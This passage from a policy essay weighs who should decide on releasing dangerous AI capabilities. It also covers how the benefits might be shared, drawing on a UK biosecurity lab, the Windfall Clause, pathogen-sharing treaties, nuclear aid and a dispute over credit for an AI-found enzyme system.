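|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Knows its own model best | Profits from releases and from trade secrets | Hours or days | Weak, because the public didn't choose it |
| Government | Has secret information about attackers, but fewer AI specialists | Political, military and trade aims | Days for an order, years for a law | Strong if it acts under a clear law |
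| Expert panel | Knows its field in depth | Members may want their field to continue | Weeks or months | Depends on who appoints it |
| Safety institute | Can compare models from several companies | Needs companies' cooperation and a government's money | Days or weeks | Borrowed from the government behind it |
| Public panel | Has to learn from witnesses | Usually small | Months | Strong if its members are representative |

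The argument for letting companies decide is that they can act before anyone else knows there is a problem. Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do and restricted it without waiting for an order. Requiring government approval for every step would have slowed the partners who were repairing software. But a company has to weigh danger to the public against its own income, and Anthropic says it can't promise to hold back alone.

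When each developer decides for itself what to release, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. A government can greatly reduce this problem by imposing the same rule on every company under its authority. Governments may also have evidence of an attacker's plans that they cannot share. However, officials might use a safety power for other purposes, such as favouring a company or gaining a trade advantage, and secrecy makes this hard to detect.

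Safety institutes are best at finding out what a model can do. In the dispute over Fable, the most useful question was whether weaker models could produce the same results, and an institute with access to many companies' models could answer it within days. Its answer would be more convincing than Anthropic's. But a test can't determine how much risk is worth taking for a new medicine, and institutes generally have no power to stop a release.

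Expert panels are more useful for scientific findings, where the danger may depend on a detail that only specialists understand. The bird-flu board could assess a paper on bird flu in ferrets much better than a general AI institute. Such a panel needs some members from outside the field, since people who have spent their careers on a subject rarely conclude that the work should stop.

Public panels are too slow to judge individual releases, but they could help set the rules in advance. Biologists and AI companies have no special right to decide how large a chance of an outbreak people should accept in return for faster drug development, because that is not a technical question. The Cambridge residents showed that non-specialists can learn enough to make a reasonable decision about difficult science, though they were considering only one kind of experiment in one city.

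These strengths are a reason to divide the work. Legislators should set the limits on acceptable risk after consulting the public, and independent institutes should test whether a model stays within them. Companies can then make ordinary release decisions. A government should be able to stop a release in an emergency, but it should have to give the company its reasons, let a court review them in private if necessary, and lift the order after a fixed period unless it can justify an extension. In June, the public had no assurance that any of these arrangements were in place.

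That arrangement would still not cover most training methods and scientific findings, because a small research group can publish one in an afternoon without asking anybody. Requiring permission for every paper would do far more harm than good. It would be better to set up a standing panel that any group could consult in confidence and that promised an answer within a few weeks. Funders could pay for the panel and require grantees to consult it on the few kinds of work most likely to produce something dangerous. Funders can set this condition before the research begins, when the group can still change its plans.

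## Who gets the benefits?

Whoever decides on a release also influences who gains from it. Benefit sharing means passing some of the gains from a technology to people who didn't develop it. Those gains can be access to the technology, money or knowledge it generates, or credit for a discovery. People often receive one without the others. For example, a university laboratory may get free use of a model but no share of its developer's profits.

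The existing arrangements cover general AI models, dangerous viruses and nuclear technology, so they are only indirect evidence for by-products of safety research.

### Free models for scientists

Anthropic offers scientists 10,000 seats on a Claude team plan for one year. A standard seat is free, and a premium seat, with five times the usage limit, costs $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit research institution must register before adding the laboratory's other researchers. Researchers who need more computing can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Most earlier credits went to biologists, and Anthropic now wants applications from other sciences too.

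UNESCO counted nearly 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, so 10,000 seats would cover about one in 900. Anthropic plans to offer well over 10,000. The offer is most valuable to laboratories that couldn't otherwise pay. However, independent scientists can't get a seat, and a laboratory that comes to rely on Claude may have to pay full price after a year.

A virologist with $50,000 in credits can ask more questions, but the Opus limit on biologists and chemists prevents them from using Anthropic's best public model. The announcement invites scientists "around the world" and names no excluded countries, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere.

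OpenAI limits its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind to the United States, so a university laboratory in Nairobi would need a paid agreement or a biodefence project to use the model. OpenAI does let people use related software, Rosalind Workbench, without approval for the model itself. Workbench includes guided ways to check and analyse sequencing data.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government promised £100 million of public money, according to its statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits and technical help. Both will give the lab vetted access to their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp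 Research, a London company that builds AI models of biology, will contribute expertise and tools.

The lab will be an independent non-profit but will work closely with government agencies for public health, animal disease and defence. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. It promised a scientific advisory committee but didn't name the members. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. The government doesn't appear to have named a director since.

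Up to two-thirds of the £300 million is therefore support in kind. The lab can spend the credits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), so it can't use them to hire a virologist or buy a freezer. The credits may also cost the companies less than their face value, particularly if the companies have spare computing power.

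The credits could make the lab dependent on its donors. Its scientists will build software and habits around two suppliers, and when the credits run out they will have to pay those suppliers or rebuild their software. They may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a donor, which matters because the lab will study biological risks that AI makes worse. The connections are personal as well as financial. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This is a good reason for the government to publish the terms of the donations, though it isn't evidence of improper influence.

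On the other hand, public money can pay for the staff and the building. The two main suppliers are also rivals. To do its job well, the lab also needs vetted access, which money alone wouldn't secure.

Depending on American policy may be a bigger problem than depending on credits. The US order of June 2026 cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's strongest models with almost no warning. If that happened during an outbreak, a British lab with millions of pounds in credits couldn't spend them. The lab would reduce this risk by keeping a capable open-weight model on its own computers for essential work.

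The government says the lab will help "the UK and the world" respond faster to outbreaks. Its statement doesn't set out the terms on which other countries would receive a vaccine or a detection tool.

### A promise about enormous profits

Free seats and credits give people access to a product but no claim on the wealth it creates. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The share it gives away rises as its profits grow relative to world economic output.

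The table applies their illustrative rates to a world economy of $120 trillion, a round figure close to its present size.

| Part of the year's profit | In dollars | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

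Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, as with income tax. A company that earned $2 trillion would give nothing from the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of its profit. Saudi Aramco reported a profit of $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits of any company. It would have given only about $0.6 billion, with brackets based on that year's world output.

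Companies can agree more easily early on, while none of them knows whether it will win. The promise will probably never cost a given company anything, and making it could bring goodwill from governments and employees. But the promise is also easy to doubt, because a company would owe hundreds of billions only if it were rich enough to afford to fight over every clause in court. It could also reduce the profit it reports by moving money between subsidiaries or spending everything on new data centres.

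Directors might worry that such a pledge would breach their duty to shareholders, though O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law would probably allow it. Some critics would prefer a tax, which is compulsory and leaves the spending to an elected government. But a country taxes companies mainly for its own benefit, so if most of the profit arises in the United States, a tax there does little for someone in Malawi, whereas a pledge could pay people anywhere.

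No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI came fairly close in 2019, when it capped its earliest investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and instead gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The non-profit therefore stands to gain a lot if OpenAI succeeds, but its board chooses who benefits. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but this is a personal promise and doesn't bind the company.

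The clause would also not cover many by-products. If a safety team published a cheap blood marker and hundreds of laboratories used it, it may not make any single company a windfall. Patients would already benefit from cheaper tests, so that needn't be a failure.

### What countries have learned from sharing pathogens

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses how countries could share AI's benefits through computing power and other resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for countries that lack the computers, data and training to use AI. These remain proposals, but countries have already tried to write binding rules for biological material.

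Under the Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014, a country can control access to the plants, animals and microbes in its territory. A company that wants a sample may need the government's consent and an agreement on what the country gets back, such as royalties or joint research. The rules suit physical samples much better than data. A researcher can now download a DNA sequence without touching the organism, and when a model is trained on millions of sequences, there is no clear way to tell which country's microbe contributed to a result.

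The countries behind the protocol responded with the Cali Fund, which opened in 2025. They ask large companies that profit from genetic data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of revenue, but payment is voluntary. The United States, where many of these companies are based, has never joined the protocol.

Holding pathogen samples gave poorer countries more bargaining power. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's (WHO) laboratories, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic flu under which countries share samples, and manufacturers contribute money and promise some of their vaccines or other products.

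The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain beyond flu. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* says the system should put the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on equal footing". Countries can't sign and ratify the agreement until they finish an annex with the detailed rules.

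WHO member states have had trouble agreeing on who must promise what. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted to allow anonymous access to genetic sequences. Anonymous access is quick, which helps in an outbreak. But if nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can ask it for vaccines in return, and developing countries would be giving away data with no guarantee of a benefit.

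*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates' views were converging on issues such as which laboratories and databases would take part, though without consensus. It was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that focuses on developing countries. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for approving the annex.

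The dispute over anonymity also arises in AI. Anyone can download an open dataset such as Goodfire's database of genetic variants. This is excellent for research but leaves no way to attach conditions to later profits. A hosted model requires users to log in, so its developer could ask them to share what they gain. Registration can serve both safety and benefit sharing, though users lose some speed and privacy.

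A country without an AI industry has less to bargain with than Indonesia had. It may have useful health records, unusual DNA data or minerals for making chips, but no AI company needs its permission to train a model on data that is already public. It can still offer not to develop or spread dangerous systems of its own.

### Access in return for restraint

Nuclear technology is the longest test of that bargain. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the United States began supplying other countries with research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, carried out inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended the bargain to all its members without nuclear weapons, which agreed not to acquire them and kept their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

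The bargain failed badly in India, which never joined the treaty. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, so the wish for weapons may have led to the aid rather than resulted from it. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes weren't significantly more likely to get the bomb. The programmes increase a country's technical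 ability, but they also attract attention and make it more vulnerable to sanctions.

Both could be right, because Fuhrmann studied aid agreements and Miller studied power programmes. Their findings together suggest that the danger depends on what a country receives and how closely others watch it.

Hosted AI has the advantage that its developer can switch off a model within minutes, whereas Canada couldn't take its reactor back from India. Open weights can't be taken back either, and the recipient can also copy them for everyone else.

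Restraint is harder to verify in AI than in nuclear technology, because inspectors can measure nuclear material but can't count copies of a file. A country also loses little by breaking its promise if an equally able open model will be available within a year. The bargain would therefore work best if it offered things that are hard to copy, such as large amounts of computing power, or early access to defensive tools, which is valuable even if it lasts only a few months.

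### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Sharing credit costs a company no money, but scientists' jobs and grants depend on receiving it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found the same system.

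Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge collection of genetic sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA segments beside an unusual enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

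Nobody knows yet what the new system does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing (CNN report, Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

Mario Rodríguez Mestre had recently completed his doctorate at Copenhagen, where his group says it had studied the system for four years. He had put drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses into his private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", but that he couldn't show the company had deliberately taken his work. He suggested that information from his work might somehow have entered Claude's training, or that Anthropic's scientists might have guided the search more than the announcement implied. He thought the second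 explanation was more plausible. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied getting the finding from his group.

Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, has some evidence for Claude's role. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also traced this behaviour to particular signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Interpretability is an unusual kind of evidence in a dispute about credit. It supports the claim that the model could spot the pattern without a hint, but it can't show how much the scientists' choice of enzyme and database helped, or what the model had learned from earlier research.

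Those choices may have mattered a lot. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Experts like these know which enzyme families are promising, so two groups could easily arrive at the same system without any leak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

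An outsider could test for a leak fairly directly. With Mestre's permission, Anthropic could let an auditor check whether his conversations were in the training data. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he uploaded anything. If that model found the repeats too, his files couldn't be the reason.

Anthropic now sells a research tool to biologists and runs a biology laboratory that competes with some of them. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving such tools unpublished results. Those who withhold their results will get less help, even if Claude never learned anything from Mestre.

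Disputes over who made a discovery first may become more common as scientists use the same models. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes an MIT student and two University of California cryptographers who used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on the same quantum cryptography problem. They submitted their papers three hours apart. A three-hour lead is weak evidence of who contributed more, so researchers will need dated records of what they asked, what the model produced and what they added.

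### Who can own a finding made with AI?

A US federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an AI system can't be an inventor, in a case brought by Stephen Thaler, who wanted a patent to name his AI system as the inventor. The patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", according to the law firm Steptoe. The guidance applies the same standard to inventions made with AI as to any other invention. At least one person must have had a definite idea of the complete invention, including every feature the patent claims, that was clear enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make it work.

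Steptoe's example is Insilico, a company whose AI-designed drug has reached the last main stage of clinical trials. Insilico used one AI system to look for disease targets and another to design molecules, but its patents name only people, which formally satisfies the rule. Steptoe thinks that people had some role in the inventions but that AI had a substantial one too, so a rival might ask in court which ideas the named inventors came up with themselves.

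This gives companies conflicting incentives. A company that wants attention will emphasise how little its scientists did, but to get a patent it has to show that a person conceived the invention. Anthropic's claim that Claude worked autonomously could therefore cause problems if the company tried to patent the initial finding.

The natural DNA probably couldn't be patented, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolating a gene doesn't make it an invention. A gene-editing tool built from the enzyme could still qualify, and the inventors would be the people who worked out how to build it. Most of the money from such a discovery may therefore go to whoever does the later laboratory work, even if Claude or Mestre gets the credit for noticing the system.

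Under the ordinary terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, scientists who use a hosted model generally keep whatever rights exist in its answers. But if the model supplied the whole idea, there may be no human inventor and so no valid patent. Anyone could then use the finding once it was public. That would help poorer countries get cheap copies of a drug, but no company might be willing to pay for the trials, because competitors could copy the drug as soon as the trials succeeded.

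### Does restricting access widen inequality?

The clearest evidence that restricted access spreads the benefits unevenly is the terms of the access programmes, which have often put American organisations first. Vetting also favours well-known institutions with compliance staff. A small laboratory in a poor country may do equally careful work but have nobody to complete the application. Even a temporary restriction can have lasting effects if early users publish first, win the grants and file the patents.

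Some biologists object to the restrictions themselves. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that Anthropic exaggerates biological danger and could provoke regulation that delays new treatments. The piece is more opinion than evidence, but the concern about delay is reasonable. People with little access to existing medicine often have the most to gain from cheaper discovery.

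The reply is that poorer countries would also suffer from misuse, perhaps more than richer ones. University of Cambridge research published in July found that Boko Haram, a militant group that has killed many thousands of people in Nigeria and its neighbours, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that this included help with combat operations, designing explosive devices and propaganda.

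That case only partly supports restricting biology. It involved explosives and widely available tools, so looser or tighter vetting of biologists would have made no difference. The stronger argument is that people are unequally protected in an outbreak. At the end of 2021, roughly one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a dose of Covid vaccine, compared with about three in four in rich countries. Countries would probably face a man-made epidemic with the same unequal health systems.

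Neither argument justifies selecting scientists by nationality to prevent misuse. A country's poverty doesn't show whether a particular laboratory is safe. Poorer countries also have the greatest need for defensive tools. Because the knowledge behind a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge behind a weapon, a rule that keeps their scientists away from dangerous biology also keeps them from some of what they need to protect themselves.

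Developers could keep the safety check and still reduce much of the inequality. They could pay a trusted regional body, such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, to vet laboratories in its area and help them meet the security requirements. This would cost more than approving only familiar universities, and developers would have to trust the regional body's judgement. They could begin by publishing how many applications they receive and approve from each country, which would show whether the current checks exclude careful scientists in poorer countries or whether few of them apply.
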